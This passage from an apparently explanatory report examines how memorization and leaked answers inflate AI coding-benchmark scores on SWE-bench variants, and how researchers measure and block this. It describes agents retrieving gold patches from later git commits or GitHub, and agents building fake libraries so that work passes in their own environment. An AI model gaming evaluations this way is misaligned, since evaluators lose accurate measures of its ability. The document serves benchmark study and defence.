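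Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tried to measure how common such recall is. Human experts divided each issue text in Verified into pieces, ordered from general to specific. The model first saw the task's name and a few of the general pieces. After each round, the experts looked for correct, task-specific details that had not yet appeared in the prompt. They then either revealed more of the issue or pressed the model for more concrete evidence. They sorted the outcomes into four groups:

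- no valid recall
- recall of affected files or of names in the code
- recall of the logic of the repair
- recall of lines from the patch or details of the tests

For every model they examined, Chen and colleagues found clear evidence of leakage in more than 65% of the tasks, and recall of patch lines or test details in more than 18%.

These figures also lack a clean control. Chen and colleagues had 110 SWE-rebench tasks created after the release of GPT-5.4-mini, one of the models they studied, but used them only to check a different experiment, in which they rewrote repositories to look unfamiliar. Because they did not ask the same questions about unseen tasks, the rate of lucky guesses is unknown. The 65% figure is especially likely to be inflated by guessing, since it includes tasks in which a model only named a file or a function. In Liang and colleagues' test, the average model named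 a correct file for half of the newer issues. The 18% figure is harder to explain by guessing, although a one-line fix can follow almost directly from a detailed issue description.

### Looking for traces of a repository

BenchChecker, the method Wu and colleagues used to study exposure to bug-fixing benchmarks, first tests whether a model was trained on a particular repository at all.

The test looks for code that a model would be unlikely to produce unless it had seen the repository. It collects patterns that occur repeatedly in the repository, since models memorize repeated text more readily. From these it picks words that are rare in other projects and hard to predict from the preceding code. For example, the names `getOptions` and `enableTypeCheck` repeatedly appear together in one repository. A query might give the model the code up to the second name and ask it to continue. Wu and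 colleagues collect many responses to each query and count a hit if any response contains the missing word.

A model will sometimes score a hit on a repository it has never seen. Let *P*₀ be the probability of such a chance hit, *n* the number of queries and *k* the number of hits. The probability of getting at least *k* hits by chance is then

*p* = Σ C(*n*, *i*) × *P*₀ⁱ × (1 − *P*₀)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = *k* to *i* = *n*

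Here C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* of the *n* queries are hits. Suppose a model scores four hits in ten queries and the chance rate is 0.1. The probability of getting exactly four hits by chance is 210 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9⁶, or about 0.011. The probability of five or more is a little under 0.002, so the probability of at least four is *p* ≈ 0.013. A model that had not seen the repository would do this well about once in 77 attempts.

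The result depends heavily on the chance rate. Wu and colleagues found that a rate of about 0.08 worked best for Python and 0.2 for Java, whose code is more regular and easier to predict. At 0.2, the same four hits give *p* ≈ 0.12, which is weak evidence. For closed models, Wu and colleagues therefore estimated the rate separately for each model, using repositories created after its training cutoff.

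The formula also assumes that the queries are independent. If four queries come from copies of the same passage, four hits are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. Wu and colleagues remove near-duplicate queries to reduce this problem, but they acknowledge that the assumption holds only approximately. The version of the formula they use also gives more weight to hits on rarer and less predictable words.

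This probe has better controls than most. Wu and colleagues checked it on three open models trained on The Stack v2, whose contents they could look up. The controls were 100 Python and 100 Java repositories created after the dataset's snapshot. The probe detected every repository in Verified that the models had trained on and wrongly flagged at most 1% of the controls. It did less well on some other benchmarks. On BugSwarm, another Python benchmark, it wrongly flagged 29% with one model.

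About 90% of the false alarms came from reused code. A repository created in 2024 can contain code copied from an older project, and a model trained on the older project may complete the copy correctly. Reused code could also cause false alarms in the test of a closed model.

The share of false alarms also depends on the choice of words. It rose to 49% when Wu and colleagues dropped the requirement that the words be rare elsewhere, and to 32% when they allowed words that are easy to predict from the preceding code.

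Wu and colleagues used this test, at the usual threshold of *p* < 0.05, to find signs of Verified's repositories in every closed model they tested. They had expected this because all the repositories are popular. The result shows that the models were trained on some version of Django or SymPy, but not which issues or fixes were in their training data.

BenchChecker's second stage narrows this down without querying the model. It checks whether the repository still contained the gold patch, or code that closely resembles it, at the model's training cutoff. If the comparison is inconclusive, the method puts the code from the cutoff date into the buggy version and runs the task's tests. In trials on Verified with The Stack v2, this stage found 98% of the patches that were in the training data and wrongly flagged 10% of those that were not.

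The model probably encountered the answer to a flagged task, but the two stages don't show whether it remembers that answer. They also miss answers that reached the model through issue discussions or other text, because they compare only code.

Wu and colleagues also tried four established methods that use the probabilities a model assigns to each token, which should be higher for text it was trained on. These probabilities are available for open models, but most companies do not reveal them for closed ones. The methods were often good at recognizing a whole repository, but they did about as well as chance at separating patches that had been in the training data from patches that had not. Many fixes are too small for the methods to detect. In one Astropy task, the gold patch replaces the value `1` with the word `right`, and the methods gave almost the same score to the code before and after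 the change.

### Repeating a task and comparing patches

Another way to test for memory is to examine the patches a model writes for a task. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Verification*, had Claude Opus 4.6 attempt nine Verified tasks five times each, in separate sessions. In the main experiment, the model saw the issue text but not the repository. Song reasoned that a model recalling a patch would write the same one every time, while the patches of a model working out a solution would vary somewhat.

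On django__django-11451, all five patches were identical and matched the gold patch. The model wrote each one without analyzing the problem first, in 4.5 seconds on average. The username task gave a similar result. On astropy__astropy-13236, the model analyzed the problem first, took 16.8 seconds and wrote five different solutions. In separate runs where Song gave it the repository, none of its five patches resolved the task. Claude Opus 4.5's ability to quote the deleted lines therefore did not predict how its successor would handle the fix. Song concludes that a task can be contaminated for one version of a model and clean for another.

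A model can also produce identical patches without remembering the task. A simple fix leaves little room for variation, especially when the issue text suggests the solution, as the username report does. Song chose control tasks that most ranked systems had failed to solve, so they were probably harder than the suspected ones. Difficulty alone might explain why the model's answers to them were longer, slower and more varied. Nine tasks and one model are too few to separate the effects of difficulty and memory. Easy tasks created after the model's cutoff would make a better control.

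A simpler check compares successful patches with the gold patch. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) did this for a set of refactoring tasks, in which an agent has to reorganize code without changing what it does. The score is the number of added lines that appear in both patches divided by the number that appear in either, so 1 means the added lines are the same and 0 means none match. The average was 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.35 for GPT-5.4.

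These averages make it unlikely that the models copied most of their solutions word for word, but they could still have copied a few. Even independently written patches would overlap somewhat, because refactoring often moves existing lines and most of these tasks specify parts of the new code's structure, but it is unclear by how much. Raghavendra and colleagues say that the check does not prove the absence of contamination.

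Wu and colleagues avoid patch comparison for a more general reason: it can produce both false positives and false negatives. A model may write the developers' patch because the issue text points to it, and a model that remembers the idea behind a fix may express it in different code.

### From recall to a solved task

A model that fails a probe may still remember something useful, and its results can vary widely between probes. In Liang and colleagues' tests, o3-mini named the faulty file in 68% of the Verified tasks, slightly above the average, but the code it wrote overlapped less with the developers' code than any other tested model's did. Either the file-naming test mostly measured good guessing here, or the code-writing test missed knowledge that the model had. Results also depend on how the question is worded, so OpenAI let GPT-5 try different approaches over 15 turns.

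Most of these probes also look for file paths, patches or code, so they can miss knowledge that a model picked up elsewhere. For example, asking GPT-5.2 to recite the gold patch might not have revealed that it knew of the parameter `edit_only`.

Successful recall also doesn't show that an agent used the memory when it solved the task. During a real test, nobody gives the agent hints and asks it to recite the fix. It searches the repository, reads the code and runs experiments, and may find the solution that way whether or not it could have recited it. In some cases, relying on the memory would even do harm. An agent that relied on GPT-5.2's recalled patch for django__django-11451 would have had to notice that the new line was in the wrong place.

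Repair attempts give better evidence that an agent used its memory of a task, particularly when the agent supplies a detail that it could not have found in the issue or the code. OpenAI first noticed signs of contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, including the one that requires `edit_only`. Such cases are uncommon because a hidden test must check for something that the issue does not state, and the model's reasoning must reveal how it knew. When a task is clear and fair, an agent that remembers the answer can submit the same patch as one that works it out.

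## How much memorization raises scores

Even clear evidence that a model remembers benchmark tasks does not show how much memory adds to its score. The most direct experiment would train the same model twice, once with the benchmark's answers and once without, and compare resolve rates. That would be very expensive for a leading model, so researchers rely on indirect comparisons. Some remove suspect tasks and rescore the rest. Others disguise the code so that memory is harder to use, or look for solutions that seem to depend on information the agent did not have. For recent models on SWE-bench Verified, estimates range from about 1 to 14 percentage points, and each method also measures effects other than memorization.

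### An early comparison by date

In 2023, the SWE-bench team, Jimenez and colleagues, compared models' scores on tasks from before 2023 with their scores on tasks from that year, giving each model the files that the developers had edited. Most models did about equally well on both sets. GPT-4 did worse on the newer tasks, but the team had run it on only a quarter of the benchmark. The team took the similar scores as an encouraging sign that models were not simply reproducing later versions of code they had seen.

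The test was weak, however, because even the best model resolved under 5% of the tasks. If memory had helped it with a few older tasks, the difference would have been too small to notice.

### Removing suspect tasks

Wu and colleagues used BenchChecker to flag the tasks whose fixes were probably in each model's training data. They then rescored published submissions on the remaining tasks, here called clean. They report the change as a relative drop, the fall in the resolve rate divided by the original rate. For example, a fall from 80% to 72% is 8 percentage points but a relative drop of 10%.

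The relative drop ranged from 5.2% to 11.8% for the ten highest-ranked submissions to SWE-bench Verified in October 2025, and from 9.9% to 55.9% for the top ten on the Java part of Multi-SWE-bench. Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination distorts Multi-SWE-bench more. But the largest drops in percentage points were almost the same, at 8.3 on Verified and 8.7 on Multi-SWE-bench. The relative drops on Multi-SWE-bench are larger mainly because its scores are much lower.

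These figures are also based on very few tasks. The 55.9% relative drop is for an agent running Llama 4, which solved 20 of all 128 tasks (15.6%) and 4 of the 58 clean ones (6.9%). If two more of the 20 tasks it solved had been clean, the drop would have been 34%.

The top submission on Verified, an agent called TRAE running the model Doubao-Seed, shows another difficulty with the method. It resolved 78.8% of all tasks and 74.7% of the clean ones:

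| Estimated time for the fix | All tasks solved | Clean tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 169 of 194 (87.1%) | 48 of 57 (84.2%) |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 205 of 261 (78.5%) | 73 of 91 (80.2%) |
| 1 to 4 hours | 19 of 42 (45.2%) | 9 of 25 (36.0%) |
| Over 4 hours | 1 of 3 (33.3%) | 0 of 1 (0%) |
| Total | 394 of 500 (78.8%) | 130 of 174 (74.7%) |

The clean set contains a larger share of hard tasks. Fixes of one to four hours make up 8.4% of Verified but 14.4% of the clean set, so an agent would score lower on the clean set even if memory gave it no help at all. To correct for this, one can take TRAE's clean score in each of the four groups and weight it by that group's share of the full benchmark:

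0.388 × 84.2% + 0.522 × 80.2% + 0.084 × 36.0% + 0.006 × 0% ≈ 77.6%

Correcting for differences in difficulty shrinks the gap from 4.1 points to 1.2. It also reduces the largest fall in the top ten, for an agent running Claude Sonnet 4, from 8.3 points to 5.3, and the fall for the better of the two GPT-5 agents from 7.4 points to 4.1. Difficulty therefore explains part of the drop, but usually not all of it.

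Wu and colleagues also argue that models rely more on memory as tasks get harder. On fixes that take one to four hours, the relative drops in the top ten were between 20% and 29%. On fixes that take 15 minutes to an hour, which make up more than half of the benchmark, the results ranged from a 3.4% drop to a 2.1% rise.

The evidence from the harder tasks is weak because the clean set has at most 25 of them. TRAE solved nine, and two more would have brought it to 44%, almost the same as its 45.2% on all tasks of that length. The agreement among the ten submissions is also weaker evidence than it seems, since seven of them run Claude 4 models on the same 25 clean tasks.

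Tasks can also differ in ways the time estimates do not capture. All ten submissions solved 61 of the clean tasks. The developers changed a single file in 49 of these, and the issue text included a suggested solution in 21. One issue, from the web framework Flask, is a request for a `ValueError` when a component has an empty name, and the gold patch adds that error. All ten submissions failed another 25 clean tasks. None of those issues included a suggested solution, and 15 of the fixes spanned several files. If the clean set has more vaguely described tasks than the flagged set, its lower scores may not be due to memorization, and reweighting by time would not correct for that difference.

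Other errors lower the estimate. BenchChecker checks only the code as it stood at the training cutoff, so it counts a task as clean if programmers had rewritten the fix by then, even though the model may have trained on an older copy. For models trained on complete repository histories, Wu and colleagues suggest the stricter rule of excluding every task from a repository the model has seen. On Verified, that would leave no tasks for any of the closed models they tested, since all of them showed signs of having seen every repository.

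### Disguising the repository

Chen and colleagues kept all the tasks but changed how the code looked. An agent that relies on remembering Django's files and names should do worse when they no longer match its memory. Their system, SchrodingerRepo, changes a task at four levels:

- **Issue text:** One language model rewrites the issue, and another checks that the new version keeps all the requirements.
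- **Names:** Files, modules, classes and functions get new names. For example, Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. The agent sees and types only the new names, while software translates its commands and runs them on the original code.
- **Order:** The functions and classes in a file appear in a different order.
- **Implementation:** A model rewrites the code around the bug so that it looks different but behaves the same.

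The changes to order and implementation affect only files or passages that the gold patch touches. Chen and colleagues kept such a change only if the task's pass-to-pass tests still passed and its fail-to-pass tests still failed, so the agent faced the same bug. They made three disguised versions of each task and averaged the results. These are the resolve rates on Verified:

| Model | Original | All four changes | Issue text only | Names only | Order only | Implementation only |
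|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 44.6% | 37.2% | 43.0% | 43.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 46.8% | 40.4% | 43.4% | 44.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 70.8% | 66.8% | 72.0% | 70.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (300 tasks) | 56.7% | 42.3% | – | – | – | – |

The full disguise, which combined all four changes, lowered scores by 6.0 to 14.4 points, and most of the loss came from renaming. For DeepSeek, renaming alone lowered the score as much as the full disguise did. Rewording the issue made no difference to the two GPT models, which suggests that they were not relying on its exact wording.

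The 14.4-point drop is not comparable with the others because Chen and colleagues, to save money, tested Gemini only on the 300 tasks for which their recall experiment had found the strongest signs of leakage. A much smaller drop on the other 200 tasks would have been good evidence that memorization caused the larger one.

The disguise mainly made the code harder for agents to navigate. DeepSeek's average number of actions per task rose from 46 to 100, and more than 80% of the extra actions went into exploring the code rather than editing or testing it. In one Django task, an agent needed 37 actions with the original names and 217 with the new ones, but submitted the same patch both times. Each run stopped after 250 actions, so agents may have failed some disguised tasks because they ran out of steps.

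There are at least three possible reasons for the lower scores. The agent may no longer be able to recall a fix it had memorized. Its general familiarity with the project may no longer help. Or the new names may be less informative. A programmer can guess from the name `QuerySet` that the code deals with database queries, but not from `LedgerSuite`, so even someone who had never seen Django might take longer to find the bug.

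A second experiment suggests that remembered fixes do not fully explain the drop in scores. Chen and colleagues disguised three repositories outside SWE-bench and asked the models 144 questions about how the code works, which have no gold patch to remember. GPT-5.4-mini's score still fell from 70.4 to 65.7 out of 100, again mostly because of the new names. DeepSeek's fell by only about half a point.

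Chen and colleagues checked whether the disguise itself makes tasks harder by testing GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks created after the model's release. It resolved 19 tasks (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. They conclude that the disguise removes familiar cues without making the repairs harder.

A starting score this low leaves little room for a drop. On Verified, GPT-5.4-mini lost about a quarter of its resolve rate. Losing the same proportion on the newer tasks would mean four or five fewer successes, a difference that ordinary variation between runs could hide. The result makes it unlikely that the disguise lowers scores by 11 points regardless of the task set, because a drop that large would have eliminated 12 of the 19 successes. But the 19 solved tasks may also have been the easiest, with bugs that are simple to find under any names.

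The number of actions is more informative here, since it can rise whether or not the agent succeeds. With the disguise, GPT-5.4-mini took 76% more actions on Verified but only 8% more on the newer tasks, so the original names evidently gave it an advantage on Verified that it mostly lacked on the newer tasks. The increase was also larger in old, widely used repositories, as expected if the model knew them well. Wu and colleagues found a related advantage in code completion. When continuing a piece of code, models reproduced the original text up to 60% more often in repositories they had trained on.

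None of this separates a model's general knowledge of Django from its memorization of particular bug fixes. Testing on new issues from SWE-bench's own 12 repositories, disguised in the same way, would help, because the model's training data would cover those projects but could not include the fixes.

A model may be able to use some of what it memorized despite the disguise. The issue still describes the same bug, and Python's built-in functions and outside libraries keep their names, so the model might recognize a problem and recall the idea behind its solution.

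### Solving nearly impossible tasks

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. An agent without inside knowledge should nearly always fail such tasks, so these results offer another way to estimate how much memorization raises scores.

In django__django-14725, the task that requires `edit_only`, the model reasoned that its copy of the code might predate the parameter. It then decided to add the parameter itself and wrote, "Hidden tests will check new behavior."

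If all 31 solutions depended on such knowledge, they would account for 6.2 points of a score on Verified's 500 tasks, about as much as the best published score rose in the six months before February 2026 (from 74.9% to 80.9%). But OpenAI published the model's reasoning for only one of the 31 tasks. In others, the model may have guessed an unstated name from the project's usual style, which OpenAI acknowledges models can sometimes do. OpenAI also did not report how many of the 31 tasks earlier models had solved, so it is unclear how much these tasks contributed to the rise.

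The benefit of memorization could exceed 6.2 points. A model may also have memorized answers to clear, fair tasks that it would otherwise have failed, and those successes would not look suspicious.

### Screening patches for copied code

Anthropic looks for memorization in the patches that its models submit. The 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, says that a Claude model compares each patch with the gold patch and estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, how likely it is that the agent had memorized the solution. Distinctive comments count as evidence, and so does code copied word for word if other solutions were possible. The Claude model disregards similarities that any competent programmer would produce. A separate, simpler check flags long comments that match the gold patch.

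Anthropic applied both checks to every attempt by Mythos Preview and the older Claude models in the comparison. If any attempt looked suspicious, Anthropic removed that task for all the models. Because the choice of cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, it repeated the scoring across the full range of cutoffs.

Before any filtering, Mythos Preview was well ahead of its predecessor Claude Opus 4.6:

| Benchmark | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 | Lead in points |
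|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 93.9% | 80.8% | 13.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 77.8% | 53.4% | 24.4 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 87.3% | 77.8% | 9.5 |

At a cutoff of 0.7, the filter removed 8% to 15% of the tasks in each benchmark, and the lead shrank by at most 3.5 points. Mythos Preview also did better on private benchmarks that were not in any training data. Anthropic concludes that memorization does not explain the model's improvement.

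The lead shrank because the older models scored higher once the suspect tasks were removed, while Mythos Preview's resolve rate stayed about the same. The suspect tasks were therefore harder than average for the older models but not for Mythos Preview. Anthropic notes that one would expect this if Mythos Preview had memorized some of the harder tasks. One would also expect it if Mythos Preview were more capable.

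Like other patch comparisons, the filter can miss remembered ideas that a model expresses in its own code. It can also lower a model's score even if the model memorized nothing, because it tends to remove solved tasks. A patch that closely matches the developers' own usually passes the tests.

A patch that looks memorized does not always mean that the model needed its memory to solve the task. In one task, Mythos Preview worked out, built and tested its own solution. It seemed to recall the gold patch only at the end, when it reproduced the developers' helper functions exactly, so it might well have solved the task without this memory.

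Anthropic's June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 refers back to the screening of Mythos Preview and gives no new filtered scores. Mythos 5 resolved 95.5% of Verified, 1.6 points more than Mythos Preview. A distortion of up to 3.5 points could account for that entire lead, though it would matter little to a 13-point lead.

### Is the effect growing or shrinking?

OpenAI argues that higher scores on Verified increasingly reflect how much of the benchmark a model saw in training. Wu and colleagues find the opposite trend. In their data, the relative drop after filtering fell from 42.5% for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to 5.2% for Doubao-Seed, released in May 2025. They infer that newer models are better at solving unfamiliar tasks and that the benchmark still reflects real progress. The table shows the best submission for each of six models, with the falls in percentage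 points calculated from the published task counts:

| Model | Released | All tasks | Clean tasks | Fall in points | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 22.4% | 12.9% | 9.5 | 42.5% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 47.2% | 33.3% | 13.9 | 29.4% |
| Claude 3.5 | June 2024 | 62.8% | 51.8% | 11.0 | 17.6% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 68.2% | 58.9% | 9.3 | 13.7% |
| Doubao-Seed | May 2025 | 78.8% | 74.7% | 4.1 | 5.2% |
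| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 71.8% | 64.4% | 7.4 | 10.3% |

Much of this trend results from how the relative drop is calculated. Suppose memory always adds 8 points. A model that scores 20% would fall to 12% without it, a relative drop of 40%. A model that scores 80% would fall to 72%, a relative drop of only 10%. GPT-4 and GPT-5 come close to this pattern. If GPT-5 had lost the same 9.5 points as GPT-4, its relative drop would have been only 13%.

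Percentage points have a similar problem near the top of the scale because, as the earlier model of scores showed, a system that solves almost every task unaided can gain few points from memorization.

The odds of success, the number of solved tasks divided by the number of failed ones, are less sensitive to both problems. GPT-4 solved 95 of its flagged tasks and failed 273, and it solved 17 of its clean tasks and failed 115. Its odds were 2.35 times as high on the flagged tasks as on the clean ones. The ratio was 1.65 for GPT-5 and 1.44 for Doubao-Seed. The advantage on flagged tasks still shrinks by this measure, but much less, and with so few clean tasks the change could easily be chance.

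The filter itself may also make newer models look less dependent on memory. It labels 128 tasks clean for Claude 3 and 174 for Claude 4, although a later cutoff should expose a model to more fixes. The clean set can grow only if programmers rewrite or remove repaired code, so at least 46 of Claude 4's clean tasks must have had their fixes in the code at Claude 3's cutoff. If Claude 4 trained on old copies of that code, it may have seen many of those fixes, which would make its score on the supposedly clean tasks too high and the gap too small.

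The clean scores are better evidence of real progress than the shrinking gap. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the resolve rate rose by about 49 points on all tasks and by about 52 points on the clean ones. The two clean sets are not identical, and better scaffolds contributed to the rise, but such an increase would be hard to explain mainly by greater exposure to the answers.

This finding is compatible with OpenAI's claim, which concerns more recent gains. The submissions that Wu and colleagues analyzed date from October 2025 or earlier, before GPT-5.2 solved the 31 nearly impossible tasks. The rise from 74.9% to 80.9% is only 30 tasks, so even a few memorized answers could explain much of it. OpenAI did not publish filtered scores that would show whether they did. The larger jump from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview is harder to attribute to memorization, because at least 9.6 of its 13.1 points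 remained after Anthropic removed the suspect tasks at the 0.7 cutoff.

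## Answers within reach during the test

An agent that doesn't remember a fix may still be able to find it during the test. The issue text may describe the solution, the repository may hold later versions of the code, and the developers' fix is usually on a public website. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) pointed out in 2025 that such leakage can affect even tasks newer than the model.

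### Hints in the issue text

In *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) examined 251 patches that passed all the tests on the original SWE-bench. GPT-4 had written them, running in the SWE-agent scaffold. For 82 of the patches (32.67%), the issue report or the comments below it outlined the solution. In one SymPy task, the issue text contained the exact code needed. The share was almost the same on SWE-bench Verified, at 37 of 112 successful patches. When OpenAI screened that set, it did not check for issues that reveal too much.

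The 2024 figure does not show how much the hints raised GPT-4's score. The agent might have solved some of the 82 tasks without them, and a proper estimate would also need the share of failed tasks that came with hints. The count also includes solutions in the comments, which agents do not usually receive. A task with a detailed hint tests whether an agent can apply a fix rather than work one out, though Brand and Denain do not regard suggested fixes as a flaw.

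In SWE-Bench Pro, people write the instructions specially for the benchmark, and some instructions revealed too much of the solution. One, for the email program Tutanota, told the agent which error-handling block to change and in which function. The rewritten version describes only how the program should behave when decryption fails. Dan and colleagues found that a leak of this kind was the main defect in 22 of the 731 public tasks. Their engineers rejected 26 other complaints about leaked solutions, more than for any other type of defect, so it is evidently hard to tell a thorough specification from a leaked answer.

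### Later commits in the repository's history

Git, the program that records a GitHub repository's history, stores each saved change as a commit. To set up a task, the benchmark's makers copy the repository and return its files to the last commit before the fix. If they made the copy after the fix, it still contains the later commits unless someone removes them. An agent that looks through the history can then find the gold patch without an internet connection.

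In 2025, users of SWE-bench Verified reported that agents were finding answers in a repository's later history. Members of the SWE-bench team replied on Hacker News that they had tried to hide this history, but their code had not fully worked. They released new containers, the packaged environments in which agents work, without the relevant commits. They wrote that the problem affected only a tiny fraction of runs and only recent models. Another participant objected that the team had made just a quick preliminary search and had no automatic way to check old runs.

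CAISI's logs are consistent with the team's estimate. CAISI searched runs by five models on 498 Verified tasks and found that Claude Opus 4 had sometimes viewed later commits, but never the fix for the issue it was working on.

The repair did not cover SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of 300 tasks in other programming languages. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) found later commits in that benchmark's containers, which were left there because the code that built the containers cleaned only Python repositories. None of eight models scored higher after a full cleanup. Claude Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 percentage points, Kimi 2.6 lost 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash lost 2.0.

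SWE-Bench Pro had the same flaw. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, compared its public containers with copies that had the same files but no later history. They kept the internet off. These are some of the resolve rates:

| Model | Later history present | Later history removed | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder Next | 57.8% | 43.4% | 14.4 |
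| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.5% | 50.6% | 6.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.7% | 50.0% | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 56.6% | 3.3 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 58.6% | 57.5% | 1.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.6% | 53.7% | 0.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50.2% | 50.1% | 0.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.0% | 54.5% | −0.5 |

Most of the other models tested changed by less than a point. This uneven effect can distort comparisons between models. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 2.9 points above its predecessor, Opus 4.5, with the later history present, but 3.1 points below it with the history removed. Sonnet 4.6's lead over Sonnet 4.5 disappeared when the history was removed.

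Gupta and colleagues also counted the tasks that an agent solved after opening the exact commit with the gold patch. For GPT-5.4, these made up 5.3% of the benchmark, more than the 3.3 points it lost, so it could probably have solved some of them unaided. For Opus 4.6, they made up 4.7%, less than the 6.9 points it lost. The count leaves out tasks where the agent learned the answer from a different later commit, such as a follow-up change to the same code.

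When Gupta and colleagues told agents to consult the history before editing, Qwen3.6 27B's score on the public containers rose from 51.4% to 66.8%. Some of this gain could have come from older history, which is legitimate evidence about a bug. A run with the same prompt and a cleaned history would have shown how much.

An exposed history may not help an agent that has not learned to use it. *SWE-Master* (2026) describes a model whose attempts to retrieve fixes were blocked throughout training. When the developers lifted the restriction on history commands for a test, the model's score fell slightly. The paper suggests that the model had never learned to exploit such access.

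### Fixes found online

An agent with internet access may find the merged pull request, a newer release of the software or even a copy of the benchmark with its answers. Agents rarely did so in the runs that CAISI reviewed in 2025, although they had internet access to install software. OpenAI's o3 solved 2 of 498 Verified tasks after reading newer code, and the other four models solved none that way. Hamin and Edelman (2025), who introduced CAISI's findings, estimate that at least 0.1% of the Verified logs contain such successes.

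Retrieval had a much larger effect on SWE-Bench Pro. Dan and colleagues report that one frontier model copied public solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model still solved only 237 of those tasks. The other 114 account for 15.6 percentage points of its score on the 731-task benchmark.

A separate repair of the benchmark, *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (Zheng, Shang and colleagues, September 2026), produced a similar result. According to Dan and colleagues, blocking leakage turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and 15 of its failures into passes. Agents do not always get the same result twice, but chance alone should produce about as many changes in each direction, so the imbalance is strong evidence that the model had relied on leaked answers.

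In mid-2026, Cursor, which sells an AI coding tool, published an audit of agent runs. Jain describes the audit in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*. A model read the records of 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, without being told which had passed, and judged that the agent had retrieved the fix in 63% of the successful runs. Across all runs, the agent found the fix online in 57% and in the repository's history in 9%.

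Cursor then repeated the test with the history removed and internet access limited to sites that distribute software packages. Scores fell from 87.1% to 73.0% for Opus 4.8 and from 74.7% to 54.0% for Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5.

Cursor has a commercial interest in these findings. Jain's article recommends benchmarks built from private code and names the company's own CursorBench as an example. But Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, had the largest drop on SWE-Bench Pro, a result Cursor would not want to invent. The drop in scores is also firmer evidence than the 63%, which depends on another model's judgment of each run.

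Retrieving fixes inflates an agent's score by much less than the share of successes that involve retrieval. If 63% of Opus 4.8's successes involved retrieval, those successes covered about 55% of all tasks, yet its score fell by only 14.1 points without access to the answers. It could apparently solve about three-quarters of those tasks on its own. In Dan and colleagues' test, about two-thirds of the tasks solved by copying were still solved without the answer. Subtracting every success that involved a lookup would therefore greatly understate these agents' ability.

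### Why stronger agents make the leak matter more

A weak agent may not search for an existing fix, or may fail to recognize one. A stronger agent explores more widely and can infer from small clues that a fix exists. In one of Cursor's runs, an agent tried to reproduce a 2019 bug in jq, a program for processing data. The copy of jq in the test environment was newer than the fix, so the bug did not appear. The agent concluded that someone had already solved the issue and searched for the solution.

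Jain compared three versions of Claude Opus on SWE-bench Multilingual, each at its highest effort setting. Closing off the history and most of the internet lowered Opus 4.6's score by 0.3 points, Opus 4.7's by 4.3 and Opus 4.8's by 9.1. Opus 4.8 led Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points with open access but by 6.0 under the stricter conditions, so more than half of the apparent progress between the two models depended on that access.

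But more capable models do not always look up answers more often. Jain found generally smaller gaps for GPT models. Claude Opus 5, a newer model than Opus 4.8, contacted code-hosting sites in only 32 of Dan and colleagues' 642 runs with an open network. Opus 4.6 lost less than one point in Cursor's test of SWE-Bench Pro but 6.9 points in Gupta and colleagues' test, which removed only the history. The two teams used different scaffolds and prompts. Gupta and colleagues encouraged Claude models to use their tools many times, which may have led the models to look in the history more often. Jain likewise saw more attempts to retrieve fixes when the prompt told agents to keep working without stopping.

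In *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, Le, Shi and Xing (2026) saw agents search for an issue's number and copy the fix they found. Unless developers remove such runs from their training examples, the next model may learn to copy too.

### The locked test protocol

To keep the agent from looking up the fixes, Dan and colleagues removed them from the repositories' history and cut off the network while the agent worked, except for the connection to the model. They also turned off web tools that run outside the test environment, since blocking the environment's connection would not stop those. They call this a locked protocol.

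The locked protocol also has the software save the agent's patch, apply it to a fresh copy of the environment and run the hidden tests there. The original software ran these tests in the environment the agent had just used, where an agent can change installed programs and libraries as well as the project's code. Such changes may affect the grade without appearing in the patch.

This second precaution matters more once the network is closed. Dan and colleagues found cases where Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and a model called Inkling made fake versions of libraries they could not download. These solutions passed in the agents' own environments but failed in the fresh copies. A fake library inside the patch would carry over to the fresh copy, so Dan and colleagues also inspect the patches and the records of what the agents did.

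An offline agent cannot open the web pages or images that some issues link to. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) accepts this loss as smaller than the risk of leakage. Its evaluation also forbids common commands for reading the repository's history and counts an otherwise successful run as a failure if the agent used them.

Such a ban also penalizes agents that only look up when a bug first appeared, which is a normal part of debugging. Epoch AI removes only the history after the original issue, and Gupta and colleagues remove only the commits after the task's starting point, so the older history remains available in both cases. Cursor replaced the entire history with a single commit, so part of the drop it measured may come from the loss of legitimate information.

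No such protocol can remove what a model learned in training. Claude Opus 5's 99.4% under the locked protocol is good evidence that it did not need to look up the answers, but memorization may still have helped it, because the fixes in SWE-Bench Pro V2 are all older than the models that Dan and colleagues tested.

### When looking up a fix is legitimate

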